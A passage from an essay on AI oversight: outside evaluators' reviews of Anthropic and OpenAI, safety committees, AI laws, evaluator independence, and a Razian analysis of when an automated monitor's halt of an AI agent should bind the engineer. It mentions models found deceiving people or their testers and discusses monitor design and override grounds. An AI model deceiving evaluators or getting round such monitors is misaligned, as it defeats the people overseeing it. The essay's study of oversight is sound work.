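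The terms are nevertheless better than those OpenAI offered a year earlier. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) quotes contracts that required outside testers to get written approval before publishing anything. Mowshowitz welcomes the programme as a voluntary step but concludes that it falls short of Altman's promise.

### A disagreement about an early warning

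The first test of METR's new position at Anthropic came in November 2026. Anthropic regularly reports on the risks of its models, and its August report considered what could go wrong if AI took over AI research. The company had set an early warning threshold for this danger, a level that progress should reach before the danger arrives. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had in mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold.

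METR and Anthropic disagreed about how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, which the company measured against a doubling in speed. Brinsa compares the company's public and private accounts. In its public report, Anthropic described research as significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, which METR read, Anthropic put its central estimate just below two. It considered that estimate more likely too high than too low, but also thought it plausible that the true figure exceeded two. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the private indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have informed readers better than "less than two".

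Bot Mutiny reports that METR also made its own estimate for October. METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though it would not have been surprised by a factor as low as 1.3 or as high as 3. It guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the acceleration.

A rough calculation shows why both sides could be reasonable. If the pace has doubled and AI accounts for 80% of the increase, then without AI the pace would be 1.2 times the old one. Dividing 2 by 1.2 gives a speedup from AI of about 1.7 times, which is less than a doubling. If the pace has tripled, the same calculation gives 3 divided by 1.4, or about 2.1. METR's range of uncertainty therefore includes values below and above two. The October figures are only a loose guide to July, but the July evidence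 was not much more decisive.

Outsiders cannot settle the matter because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the evaluators found most informative, as METR disclosed in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". This is a reasonable concern, since publishing methods for faster progress could worsen the danger that METR was investigating. METR added that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were uncertain how to read it.

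Anthropic's board can check METR's reasoning against the full evidence, so it has less need to take the conclusion on trust. Legislators, customers and rival companies can't check the redacted parts and have to rely on METR's word or Anthropic's. In Aghion and Tirole's terms, the information is hard (verifiable) inside the company but soft outside it.

The visible consequences of METR's assessment were political. NPR reports that it raised concern about how close the leading companies were to AI that builds more powerful AI with little human help, and that some people in the field called for new regulation. METR's announced role allowed it to report that the threshold might have been crossed, but not to declare that it had been.

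That distinction matters because companies set thresholds in advance to avoid arguing about the danger once they have a product to sell. A threshold loses much of its value if the company that set it also decides whether it has been reached. Anthropic could agree to be bound by METR's verdict on that question alone and still decide for itself how to respond. This would be hard to apply in a case like this one, where the evaluator says only that a crossing was plausible. The rules would have to specify how probable a crossing must be before the warning takes effect.

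METR had more obvious influence on an earlier report. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February assessment of the same danger and concluded that the evidence in it did not support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey with coarse answer options, and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR still agreed that the risk was very low, but based this on other evidence, including its own tests. It expected Anthropic to revise the public version as the two had discussed, and published its original review alongside an updated one so that readers could see what had changed. A company can easily accept better arguments and a corrected count, but would probably find it harder to concede that it has crossed a warning line.

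### Safety committees inside the companies

Some of the strongest powers over a release belong to people inside the companies. Under the 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework for handling severe risks, a Safety Advisory Group of staff reviews test results and advises the company's leaders on whether the safeguards are good enough. The leaders decide and can reject the advice, but the board can reverse their decision.

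OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can require safety measures, including halting a release, even when the company's own risk thresholds would allow the release. The committee belongs to the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. OpenAI agreed to these powers with Delaware's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025. The company's managers cannot overrule the committee on these measures, though the foundation's board could presumably change the committee's membership.

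This gives the outside assessors' reports more weight than their contracts suggest. Transluce will send the committee its complete, unredacted findings and can take disputes about access or redaction directly to it. If Transluce discovered that an internal model was deceiving its testers, it could not tell the public or stop the model, but it could tell the committee, which can halt a release. The committee has no stated duty to act on what it receives, so the finding would still be advisory. But without first going through the managers who want to launch, it would reach people who can give binding orders.

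Anthropic has left more of the decision to management. Under the version of its Responsible Scaling Policy that applied for most of 2025, the chief executive and a designated Responsible Scaling Officer decided whether safeguards were adequate for deployment. They informed the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that elects some of the directors. The trust can use those elections to change who makes future decisions, but that is a slow way to stop a launch.

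Other developers' published frameworks tend to be vaguer. Under most of them, the company "may consider" drastic steps such as pausing development, and it is unclear who has the final decision or a veto. Several companies also measure their risk relative to competitors'. If each developer treats a danger as acceptable because others already pose it, standards can fall across the industry even if no one overrides a committee.

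### What the law can require

American states have so far concentrated on disclosure and auditing. Illinois passed the first state law requiring annual independent audits of large developers of frontier AI (the most advanced models). The audits begin in 2028, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). Yearly audits work well for checking whether a company follows its own procedures, but they are badly timed for decisions about releasing a model, because a developer may launch several models between audits.

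New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026), developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have to publish safety frameworks and report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation. These duties make it easier to hold a company to its own rules and inform officials quickly after an incident, but they do not give evaluators the power to block a launch.

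The European Union's AI Act puts general-purpose models under the supervision of the AI Office, which is part of the European Commission. The office can demand documents and evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so. The Commission can then ask the company to reduce a serious risk, or to restrict, withdraw or recall the model. These are requests under the act, but the Commission can fine a company that does not comply up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. It has had this power since August 2026.

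Outside scientists have only an advisory part in this system. A panel of independent experts can send the AI Office a formal alert about a model, and the office decides whether to investigate. The binding decision belongs to public officials, and the EU's courts can review it. The powers also concern a model's availability on the European market, so they do not clearly reach a training run or a model that a company uses only internally. (The act's separate rule on human oversight applies to high-risk systems in use.)

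In October 2026, Politico published a confidential draft of a bill that Anthropic had circulated in Congress. The Next Web's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026) reports that the government could block a model only by showing a court that the model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Evaluators would not need a licence. Safety advocates called the draft weaker than the main bill already before Congress.

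A court hearing before any ban protects companies from officials who are mistaken or politically motivated, which is a real concern when a government can favour some developers over others. But under the draft, a company could presumably keep selling the model until the government won in court, whereas under the European act, a company that defies the Commission risks a fine while it contests the order. A government that had to prove a catastrophe was imminent could also act on only the most extreme verdicts. In the release case, the evaluator found that a model often deceived people, which is a reason for caution but would rarely meet that standard.

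The draft would also have overridden some state laws. Anthropic conceded that this wording was "not precise enough" and said it would rewrite it. Depending on the final text, a federal law like this could displace the Illinois audits before the first one takes place.

An informal request, like the one that led OpenAI to limit early access to GPT-5.6, is faster than any of these procedures. But it gives a court no order to review, and there is no published standard for judging the request.

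### How independent the evaluators are

If evaluators are to have more authority, it matters whether they are free to displease the companies they examine. SE Gyges argues that METR cannot be a meaningful check on Anthropic because it is too close to the company, it has too few staff, and Anthropic could take away any authority it has.

METR itself has disclosed some of the evidence for the first charge. Some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a shared research centre that also hosts some of those employees. SE Gyges compares this with the rules for accountants, who would generally count as conflicted if they had lived with or dated the people they were auditing. SE Gyges thinks METR would probably have to withdraw by that standard. The comparison is partly fair, but accountancy has a large pool of qualified people, whereas few people can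 yet assess an advanced model's training, and many of them know one another. A strict rule might exclude most of the evaluators who understand the work.

Money is a weaker objection in METR's case. METR took no fee from Anthropic, and in August 2026 it announced that it had raised about $71 million in funding commitments in six months, which should also help with staffing. Transluce is also taking no payment from OpenAI for its pilot. OpenAI has offered to pay all its outside testers, though some decline, and it stated in its 2025 account of external testing that no payment depends on the results. Goodfire is in a more awkward position, because a possible buyer is a difficult client to criticise. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying the firm for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Goodfire's refusal suggests that it values its independence.

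Companies and evaluators have answered these worries mostly with rules about conflicts of interest and disclosure. Anthropic says evaluators should hold no equity in the company they assess, and OpenAI has protocols for disclosing conflicts and for cooling-off periods. The AI Evaluator Forum has published a standard, AEF-1, that lists minimum operating conditions for outside assessments. Transluce will use the standard to document the conditions it worked under. Apollo insists on what it calls "meta-transparency", the right to explain publicly how the terms of its access limited its work.

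Disclosure lets readers discount a report that an evaluator wrote under tight restrictions. It also gives the company a reason to restrict less, because readers who learn that OpenAI withheld something may suspect the worst. But it cannot replace the missing evidence. After METR disclosed Anthropic's redactions, the public knew that the most informative material was missing but still could not tell whose interpretation was right. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, says expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reports. If a second team could repeat an assessment under the same confidentiality rules, outsiders would have some protection against one evaluator's errors or loyalties without seeing the secrets.

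SE Gyges's last objection, that the company can withdraw the evaluator's authority, is the hardest to answer. Even evaluators who refuse a company's money need it to give them access to do this kind of work. Transluce, for example, plans a fuller assessment of OpenAI in early 2027, but the two have not settled the details, so Transluce may be writing its first report while negotiating the terms of the next one. This can encourage gentler wording even if everyone acts in good faith. A contract that the company could not end early would remove some of the pressure, and a law requiring companies to give access to evaluators chosen by someone else could remove more.

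## Verdicts that replace the decision-maker's own reasons

A law or contract can oblige a company to follow an evaluator's verdict without settling how the directors should use that verdict in their reasoning. They could treat it as one more consideration, or they could act on it instead of their own view of the model's safety. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that legitimate authority works in the second way. He developed the idea in *Practical Reason and Norms* (1975) and built a theory of political authority on it in *The Morality of Freedom* (1986).

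### Reasons about reasons

Most reasons for action come directly from people's interests, desires or moral concerns. Rain is a reason to carry an umbrella, and the nuisance of carrying it is a reason to leave it at home. Raz called these *first-order reasons*. When they conflict, people usually weigh them against each other. He thought people also have *second-order reasons*, which are reasons to act, or not to act, on other reasons. An *exclusionary reason* is a second-order reason not to act on certain other reasons.

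Raz introduced the idea with three imagined people, whom Himma (2024) discusses at length in *The Practical Otiosity of Exclusionary Reasons*. One of them, Ann, has until midnight to accept a complicated investment, but she is too tired and upset to trust her own judgement. She turns it down without concluding that it is a bad investment. Her tiredness gives her a reason not to act on her view of the investment's merits, though it doesn't affect the merits themselves.

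Jeremy is a soldier whose commanding officer orders him to take a tradesman's van. A friend gives him strong reasons to disobey. Jeremy admits that the friend may be right, but thinks the order means the decision is not his to make.

Colin has promised himself to ignore his own interests when deciding about his son's education. He wants to leave his job to write a book, but he would have to keep it if he sent the boy to a fee-paying school. His promise excludes that reason against the school, but he can still consider whether the school would suit his son. Exclusionary reasons therefore have a *scope*, the set of reasons they exclude.

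Perry (1989) explains in *Second-Order Reasons, Uncertainty and Legal Theory* that an exclusionary reason always prevails over the reasons within its scope, however strong they are, because it is of a higher order and not because it outweighs them. The decision-maker still has to weigh reasons outside its scope in the usual way.

The order gives Jeremy a first-order reason to take the van and an exclusionary reason not to act on some of the reasons for leaving it. Raz called this combination a *protected reason*. If a monitor's halt works similarly, it gives the engineer a reason to leave the agent stopped and a reason not to act on some of the reasons for restarting it.

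### The arbitrator

Raz explained which reasons an authority's ruling excludes with the example of two people who agree to accept an arbitrator's decision on their dispute. The arbitrator should decide by weighing the reasons that already apply to them, such as what each did and what each is owed. Raz called these *dependent reasons*. Under his *dependence thesis*, authorities in general should base their directives on reasons that already apply to the people they direct.

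The arbitrator's ruling is itself a reason for the parties to act. According to Raz's *pre-emption thesis*, it is a *pre-emptive reason*, meaning that it replaces the reasons the arbitrator had to weigh instead of being added to them. A party who refuses to comply because she still thinks her original argument is better defeats the purpose of going to arbitration. The ruling binds her even if the arbitrator weighed the reasons badly, because if only correct rulings were binding, the parties would keep arguing over whether this one was correct.

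Raz's other argument for replacement is that adding the ruling to the original reasons would count those reasons twice. Suppose two business partners disagree about whether to repair their shop's roof this summer, and ask an arbitrator to decide based on the state of the roof and the builders' quotes. On an invented scale, the reasons for repair weigh 5 and the reasons against weigh 4. The arbitrator rules for repair, and the ruling weighs 1, the difference between the two sides. The partners then learn that the council will close the street for most of the summer, a new reason to wait that weighs 1.5.

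Weighing everything once gives 5 for repairing the roof and 5.5 for waiting, so they should wait. If the partners add the ruling to the original reasons, they get 6 for repair against 5.5 and go ahead, because they have counted the state of the roof twice. If the ruling replaces the original reasons, they compare 1 with 1.5 and correctly decide to wait. (This leaves out any extra reason that comes from their promise to accept the decision.)

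The partners should not add the ruling to the reasons behind it, because that would count those reasons twice. But they could also avoid double counting by ignoring the ruling, or by using it as evidence of how strong the reasons are. Pre-emption, where the ruling replaces the reasons, therefore needs a further justification. *Raz, Authority, and Conceptual Analysis* (Bix, 2006) summarises it as the claim that people are more likely to do the right thing by following the authority, on matters they have no special reason to decide for themselves.

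Some monitors do not resemble an arbitrator. Anthropic's slower check reasons about the particular command, but a simple filter that blocks every command containing a certain word does no reasoning. The people who wrote the filter weighed the reasons in advance, for a whole class of commands. The engineer would still count those reasons twice if she added the block to them, but the judgement she deferred to would be a general one that may not fit her situation.

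### What a binding verdict leaves open

Pre-emption restricts only what people do. Raz held that someone under an authority may form any opinion about the merits, so long as she does not act on it. An engineer who thinks a halt was needless can still work through the log, write up her objections and ask the monitor's designers to change its settings. The halt only rules out restarting the agent because she disagrees with it. If engineers stopped thinking about halts, their company would lose its best source of information about false alarms.

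In *Requiem for a Concept*, Moore (2023) argues that Raz was wrong about what an exclusionary reason forbids. Moore distinguishes between forbidding someone to act on a reason, to count it towards what is right, and to think about it. Raz always meant the first. Moore objects that the benefit of sticking to a decision often comes from not reopening it, which saves time and avoids fresh mistakes. Raz answered that going over the arguments for amusement does no harm, but Moore points out that the danger lies in reconsidering the question as if it were still open. An engineer who spends an hour reconsidering each halt loses that hour even if she never restarts the agent, and she may find it harder to leave the agent stopped once she has convinced herself that it is safe.

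Moore also thinks the double-counting argument concerns the second kind of exclusion, because it is about adding up reasons to find the right action, whatever anyone's motives. This seems correct for the roof example. The partners add up the reasons wrongly, and acting on the same total from better motives would not correct the mistake.

A ruling also doesn't replace reasons that the authority wasn't assigned to consider. Suppose a company sets up its monitor to halt anything that could damage customers' data. After a halt, the engineer cannot restart the agent on the grounds that she rates the risk to the data lower than the monitor did. But if the halt has left the orders table locked, so that nobody can buy anything, she has a reason to restart the agent that falls outside the monitor's task. She is entitled to weigh that reason, though it may not be strong enough to justify a restart.

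The engineer's knowledge of a recent backup is harder to classify, because the backup affects how much damage the command could do but the monitor could not see it. If the monitor's task is only to judge whether a command is destructive, the engineer still decides whether the company could recover the data. If its task is to judge the overall risk, the engineer may not use the backup as a reason to override its verdict. Raz allowed the parties to ignore an arbitrator's decision if the arbitrator took a bribe or was drunk, or if important new evidence unexpectedly turned up. A nightly backup is hardly unexpected, so the company should decide in advance whether engineers may rely on it.

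### Clear mistakes and great mistakes

Some mistaken rulings must bind, because otherwise people would follow an authority only when they already agreed with it. But it seems reasonable to make an exception for the worst mistakes. Raz thought whether to do so depended on what "worst" means. In *The Morality of Freedom*, he distinguished *great* mistakes, which are far from the right answer, from *clear* ones, which are easy to recognise.

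His example is a long addition of about thirty numbers. If exactly one of them includes a decimal fraction, a whole-number total is clearly wrong, although it may be off by less than one. Another total might be off by several thousand, which is a much greater mistake but not a clear one, because nobody could tell without redoing the whole sum.

An exception for clear mistakes preserves pre-emption because people can apply it without redoing the authority's work. They glance at the authority's total and use it unless something is obviously wrong. An exception for great mistakes would require them to redo the sum every time to find out how far off the total was. They would then accept the total only when it was close to their own, so their own calculation would decide the matter. This exception would also fail to protect them from their own errors, since someone whose sum was wrong by several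 thousand would conclude that the authority had made a great mistake.

Raz took no position on whether clearly mistaken rulings lose their force. He claimed only that an authority could still do its job if they did. Perry accepts this but adds that people usually need some familiarity with the subject to spot even a clear mistake. He also distinguishes how easily someone can notice a possible mistake from how sure she can then be that it is one, two features that the addition example combines. An engineer might see at once that a halt looks odd but still be far from certain that it is wrong.

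Perry therefore proposes an *epistemic threshold*, which is how certain a person must be that an authority has erred before she should stop deferring to it. The threshold need not be complete certainty. If the authority is only moderately better than she is, and is sometimes erratic, she might do best to stop deferring once she is fairly sure it has erred.

In the agent case, the engineer thinks the monitor has made a mistake because adding an empty column is harmless. She may be right, but the mistake is not clear. To establish it, she would have to redo the monitor's job by checking whether the change locks the table while it runs, whether any other program depends on the order of the columns, and what the agent planned to do next. The mistake would be clear if the reason given in the halt notice was that the agent had deleted the orders table and the log contained no such command, or if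 the database turned out to be a test copy.

A company could therefore let engineers override a halt only on a short list of grounds that a colleague can confirm from the log in a minute. Without the colleague, an engineer in a hurry might be too quick to decide that the monitor had made a clear mistake. Most needless halts will not meet these grounds, so engineers will have to leave some harmless tasks halted until someone with the authority to lift the halt has looked at them.

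### The collision over Überlingen

Aviation has a real example of what happens when people are unsure which ruling should replace their own judgement. Large aircraft carry a traffic collision avoidance system (TCAS), which tracks nearby planes and tells the pilots to climb or descend if a collision is imminent. The systems on the two planes communicate so that one crew hears "climb" and the other hears "descend".

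On the night of 1 July 2002, a Russian Tupolev airliner and a Boeing cargo jet were converging at 36,000 feet near Überlingen, in southern Germany. The air traffic controller in Zurich was working alone at two desks, and maintenance had disabled part of his warning system and his main telephone lines. He noticed the danger late and, 43 seconds before the collision, told the Tupolev to descend. Seven seconds after he began speaking, TCAS issued instructions for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend.

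The Boeing's crew followed TCAS. On the Tupolev, the co-pilot pointed out that the TCAS instruction was to climb, but the captain in charge replied that the controller was guiding them down. The controller could not see the TCAS instructions to either crew, and he repeated his instruction to descend. Both planes descended and collided at about 34,900 feet, killing all 71 people aboard.

Either instruction would probably have prevented the collision if both crews had followed the same one. If the Boeing had stayed level, as the controller expected, it would have passed about 1,100 feet above the Tupolev. If the Tupolev had climbed, as TCAS instructed, the planes would have moved apart. The Tupolev's crew deferred to the controller, whom pilots must ordinarily obey, rather than relying on their own judgement. Two Japan Airlines jets had nearly collided seventeen months earlier after one crew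 followed a controller and the other followed TCAS.

German investigators found that the controller had noticed the danger too late and that the Tupolev's crew had descended against the TCAS instruction. But they also found that the international rules, national rules and operating manuals on TCAS were incomplete and partly contradictory. In November 2003, the International Civil Aviation Organization, the United Nations agency that sets standards for air travel, changed its procedures to make clear that pilots must follow TCAS even if a controller tells them to do something else, unless following it would endanger the aircraft.

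This rule has the structure Raz described. A pilot does not weigh the controller's instruction against the TCAS instruction, because the controller's no longer counts. The exception lets pilots act on reasons outside TCAS's task of calculating how to avoid another plane, such as a warning that they are about to stall.

The Tupolev's crew received instructions from two authorities and could have treated either instruction as replacing their own judgement. Pre-emption alone would therefore not have saved the plane, because the crew also needed a rule that ranked the authorities. AI companies could face the same problem if an automated monitor halts an agent and a safety officer orders the engineer to restart it.

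In the cockpit, each pilot's safe course depended on the other pilot doing the opposite, so even an excellent pilot could cause a disaster by departing from the shared plan. An engineer who restarts an agent may not affect anyone else's plan. The cases are more alike if a colleague has begun repairing the database on the assumption that the agent will stay stopped, because restarting it could then do damage even if the original halt was needless. The engineer also usually has more time than the pilots, who had 36 seconds after the TCAS instruction. Thinking about the instruction was itself dangerous for them, which supports Moore's point that some rulings should end deliberation as well as action.

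### Objections to exclusion

Many philosophers accept that orders and rulings matter but deny that they exclude any reasons. According to Himma, Perry and Emran Mian hold that exclusionary reasons are ordinary reasons that outweigh the reasons against them. Himma argues that weighing can explain whatever exclusion is supposed to explain. On his account, Ann has ordinary reasons not to make decisions while exhausted, and Jeremy can treat the order as a very weighty reason that only something like a gross injustice could outweigh.

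Perry's own paper is less critical of Raz. Perry calls Raz's analysis of authority essentially sound and treats exclusion as the limiting case of *reweighting*, in which a person gives a reason more or less weight than it seems to her to deserve. She gives an excluded reason zero weight.

The reply to the objection is that weight and exclusion can produce different decisions. Suppose the engineer's confidence that the command is harmless gives her a reason of weight 10 to restart the agent, and the customers who cannot pay give her another of weight 3. To prevail over her confidence by weight alone, the halt must weigh more than 10, so it will outweigh the customers' difficulty too. If the halt instead excludes her confidence and has a weight of 2, the customers' difficulty prevails and she may restart the agent. A halt that defeats a reason of 10 and loses to a reason of 3 does not fit a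 single scale of weights. Setting the weight of her confidence to zero would give the same result, but that is exclusion under Perry's description.

This shows that exclusion is a distinct way of reasoning, though not that anyone should use it. Himma could still say that the engineer doesn't need it. Exclusion is useful to a company that distrusts its engineers' judgement about which commands are harmless but trusts them to recognise when a halt is hurting customers.

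Noam Gur accepts that exclusionary reasons make sense but denies that it is reasonable to exclude valid reasons completely. If a verdict will cause serious harm, it seems perverse to tell the engineer that the harm is real but that she may not act on it. A partial reply is that exclusion rarely covers every reason. The engineer may still act on harms that the monitor was not assigned to consider, and an exception for clear mistakes removes some of the worst cases. But a company that widened these exceptions until no verdict could do serious harm would again be letting the engineer decide on the merits.

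Raz's view does require obedience when a verdict is badly wrong but not clearly wrong. He can defend this by pointing out that the engineer cannot tell these cases from the ones in which she is badly wrong and the monitor is right. Gur's objection is therefore stronger when the engineer has good evidence of her own reliability than when she is merely confident.

Daniel Whiting objects that people cannot choose which reasons they act on. Someone can decide to visit a sick relative, but cannot decide to do it out of affection rather than for the inheritance. If so, nobody can comply at will with a reason not to act on certain reasons. Moore thinks that Whiting has misread Raz, and that Raz is discussing whether reasons count towards what is right, not whether they motivate anyone.

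Verdicts to stop also allow a simpler reply. A person who does nothing has not acted on an excluded reason, so the engineer can comply by leaving the agent stopped, whatever her motives. The difficulty returns if she restarts it partly because customers cannot pay, which is a permitted reason, and partly because she thinks the monitor is foolish, which is an excluded one. Moore notes that he never saw Raz discuss mixed motives. A company cannot inspect motives, so its rules would have to depend on whether the permitted reason was sufficient by itself, and require the engineer to record that reason before restarting the agent.

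David Enoch offers a different account of how authority gives people reasons. When a grocer raises the price of milk, customers gain a reason to buy less, but only because they already had a reason to save money. The new price *triggers* the old reason. Enoch thinks orders also work by changing the facts so that they trigger reasons people already had. An engineer may already have a reason to follow the safety procedures she agreed to when she took the job, and because of the halt, following them now means leaving the agent stopped.

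Raz could accept much of this, because he also thought that a ruling draws its force from reasons that already apply. Triggering explains where a verdict's force comes from, but not whether the triggered reason replaces the engineer's other reasons or is added to them. The answer may depend on which reason the verdict triggers. If the halt matters only because it sums up the danger to the database, adding it to that danger counts the danger twice. But the monitor did not weigh the engineer's agreement to follow the procedures, so she can add that agreement to her other reasons without double-counting. Similarly, a board that has promised to abide by an evaluator's verdict has a new reason to hold the model back, and the double-counting argument does not show that this reason must replace the board's own view of the risks.

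## When following a monitor serves those it binds

On Raz's theory, a halt can replace the engineer's own reasons only if the monitor has legitimate authority over her. His account of when anyone has such authority, the *service conception*, treats authorities as a means of helping people act on reasons they already have. He revised it in *The Problem of Authority* (2006), which sets out three conditions.

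The main one is the *normal justification thesis*. Person A has authority over person B if B would conform better to the reasons that apply to her anyway if she intended to follow A's directives than if she did not. The word "anyway" excludes reasons that the directives create, so a directive cannot help justify the authority behind it.

Raz's earlier version referred to complying with reasons, which he changed to conforming to them in the 2006 version. Hershovitz (2003) had pointed out in *Legitimacy, Democracy, and Razian Authority* that someone who follows an order acts on the order and not on the reasons behind it. The most she can do is *conform* to those reasons, which means doing what they require from whatever motive. If Aaron visits his grandmother in hospital only because he hopes to run into a woman he likes, he conforms to his reason to visit her without complying with it.

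The *independence condition* limits authority to matters where deciding correctly is more important than deciding for oneself. A matchmaker might choose better spouses than most people choose for themselves, but part of the value of a marriage is that the couple chose it.

Raz also required that people be able to find out whether an alleged authority meets these two conditions, since otherwise they could not reliably tell whom to follow. They need not have investigated, but they must be able to find the answer through an inquiry suited to the importance of the matter. Raz allowed that meeting the conditions is not always enough, because other moral considerations may count.

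### Some people and some matters

Under the normal justification thesis, a monitor's authority depends on how well someone does by following it over a whole range of verdicts, so one needless stop does not disprove that authority. In the earlier illustration, a monitor checked 100,000 commands and stopped 83 dangerous ones and about 400 harmless ones. Suppose an engineer who judged each halt herself would restart 95% of the harmless commands and, by mistake, 20% of the dangerous ones. She would avoid about 380 needless stops but let about 17 dangerous commands through. Obeying every halt is better for her if a dangerous command does, on average, more than about 23 times as much harm as a needless stop.

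A senior colleague who would restart only 2% of the dangerous commands would let fewer than two of them through. For him, obeying the monitor is better only if a dangerous command is more than about 230 times as harmful.

The ratio could be in the thousands for changes to a live customer database, and both engineers should then obey. It might be five for commands that only tidy the layout of files, in which case both would do better to judge for themselves. At a ratio of 100, the monitor has authority over the first engineer but not over her colleague. On Raz's account, then, the monitor's authority varies with the engineer and the task, so a company that makes every halt binding on every engineer claims more authority than the thesis alone supports. It might still want a uniform rule, because engineers may be poor judges of which of them is the exception.

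Expertise is only part of the comparison. In Hershovitz's example, Dave is a doctor who has fallen ill. He has no reason to obey his mother, who recommends folk remedies. But another doctor may have authority over him, even if Dave knows slightly more about the disease, because being the patient could bias his judgement. Similarly, a board deciding whether to release its own model may understand the model better than the evaluator and still make a worse judgement about it, because the board has promised customers a launch date.

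A monitor can also do better because it has more information or more time. The automated monitor has processed every command in the run, and an evaluator may have tested similar models from several companies. The evaluator has also had weeks to reach a verdict, while the engineer has other work waiting. These advantages may not be enough if the decision-maker has important information that the monitor lacks, such as when the company last backed up the database.

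Coordination, by contrast, doesn't require the monitor to know anything special. Suppose two companies each have a model that they suspect is unsafe. If both hold back, each gets a payoff of 4. If both release, each gets 2. If only one releases, it gets 3 and its rival gets 0. Each company prefers to hold back if it expects the other to hold back (4 against 3), but to release if it expects the other to release (2 against 0). A verdict that binds both companies lets each expect the other to hold back.

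If releasing alone were worth 5, each company would gain by releasing no matter what its rival did, and a verdict without penalties would probably fail. Star and Delmas (2011), in *Three Conceptions of Practical Authority*, quote Raz's view that political authorities must usually have actual power to be legitimate, partly because they have to solve problems of this kind. A contract between one company and one evaluator cannot solve either version of the problem, because it leaves the rival free to release.

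The independence condition is easy to meet in the agent case. Placani (2021), in *Joseph Raz's Service Conception and the Limits of Knowability*, gives the example of a yacht club whose board bans inflatable water toys from the marina. A member who doesn't care about the toys loses nothing important by leaving the decision to the board. Similarly, an engineer has little stake in deciding for herself whether to add an empty column to a shop's database. She may lose skill if she never has to judge a halt, but that would make her future decisions worse, so it belongs in the comparison of outcomes.

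In the release case, it is less clear whose independence is at stake. Raz cared about people's freedom to shape their own lives, and a company has no such life. Its directors can say that the shareholders chose them to decide, but that claim rests on delegation rather than independence. The public has a more serious claim to decide which risks it will run, but that claim applies against the board as much as against the evaluator.

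### Whose reasons count

The service conception was designed for authorities that help the people they direct. A release verdict directs a company but mostly protects outsiders. Whether the evaluator has authority therefore depends on which reasons apply to the company.

Suppose releasing a model would earn a company $100 million but carries a 5% chance of an accident costing $10 billion, and the company would have to pay only $200 million of that. If profit is the company's only reason, its expected loss is $10 million and it should release the model. An evaluator that blocked the release would stop the company from doing what it has most reason to do, however accurate the tests were. If the company must count the whole cost of the accident, the expected loss is $500 million and it should hold the model back, so the evaluator would help it do what it already has most reason to do.

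Holding back is better even if the company gives strangers' losses less weight than its own, as long as it counts each dollar they lose as more than about 18 cents of its own money. Outsiders' expected loss is $490 million, while the company's expected profit after its own share of the damage is $90 million.

Raz's view supports the wider count. As Kirby (2017) explains in *The Service Conception*, Raz thought that people's reasons are facts and generally apply whether or not anyone recognises them. If a company has a moral duty not to endanger the public, that duty is among its reasons even if no director has thought about it. An evaluator that predicts accidents no better than the board can then satisfy the normal justification thesis if it is less inclined to ignore the people who would suffer from them. Someone who thinks that directors owe duties only to shareholders would reject this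 argument and have to rely on law or contract to make the verdict binding.

The wider count can also favour release. If the model would bring its users $600 million in benefits that the company cannot charge for, the total favours release by $200 million. An evaluator that looks only for danger would miss those benefits and could lead the company to a worse decision, given all its reasons. The evaluator's authority might then cover how dangerous the model is, but not whether the company should release it.

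The engineer's position is simpler because her job already gives her reasons to protect her employer's data and customers. She also wants to finish her shift on time, but that is a minor reason.

### A right to command

Stephen Darwall objects that doing better by obeying someone does not give that person a right to obedience. McBride (2011), in *Darwall Versus Raz on Practical Authority*, reports Darwall's main example. Darwall has prudent reasons to save for retirement and would follow them better if he simply did what a financial expert told him. No other reasons count against this. If the normal justification thesis were sufficient for authority, the expert could command him and he would have a duty to obey. But she plainly has no right to command him, so the thesis is not sufficient.

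Darwall thinks the thesis offers "reasons of the wrong kind", because the benefits of obeying someone may show that it is sensible to treat her as an authority, but not that she is one. The retiree, for example, might be foolish to ignore the expert, but he would not wrong her. In *Authority, Accountability, and Preemption* (2011), Darwall agrees with Raz that authorities give pre-emptive reasons, but argues that they can do so only because their subjects are accountable for complying.

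In his reply, *On Respect, Authority & Neutrality* (2010), Raz agreed that the expert has no practical authority but denied that she meets the normal justification thesis. Once she has named the best fund and Darwall believes her, he knows as well as she does which fund to choose, so he no longer does better by obeying. Raz suggested that the thesis is not met when the only reason to think an instruction correct is that it expresses an expert's view. He contrasted this with instructions that coordinate people or set a boundary where none was settled.

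McBride draws two principles from this reply. The first is that the thesis is not met for a matter if instructing someone leaves her knowing as much about it as the instructor. The second is that the instructor has authority only if the subject can know that the instructor knows better. The second principle explains how an instruction can pass on knowledge, since a person with no reason to trust an expert learns little from hearing the expert's opinion.

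The reply deals with the counterexample but leaves many monitors with less authority. A halt that only conveys a reliable judgment that a command is dangerous is like the expert's recommendation. If an engineer believes the command is dangerous, the danger itself already gives her a reason to leave the agent stopped. The reply also fits badly with the usual examples of the service conception, such as Hershovitz's patient who knows no medicine and takes the drug his doctor chooses.

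Raz could answer that the engineer in the agent case still needs an instruction because she doesn't believe the monitor. But a retiree who distrusts his financial adviser needs an instruction just as much, and that need doesn't make it any more plausible that the adviser has a right to command him.

Some release verdicts set a standard as well as report an expert's opinion. No fact about a model determines exactly how much deception is too much, so if an evaluator sets the limit at 2% of conversations, the company gains a standard it could not have found by studying the evidence more carefully. Raz thought that instructions of this kind still met the thesis. But evaluators are experts mainly on whether a model has exceeded the limit, so it would be odd if they had only theoretical authority over that question and practical authority over where to set the limit.

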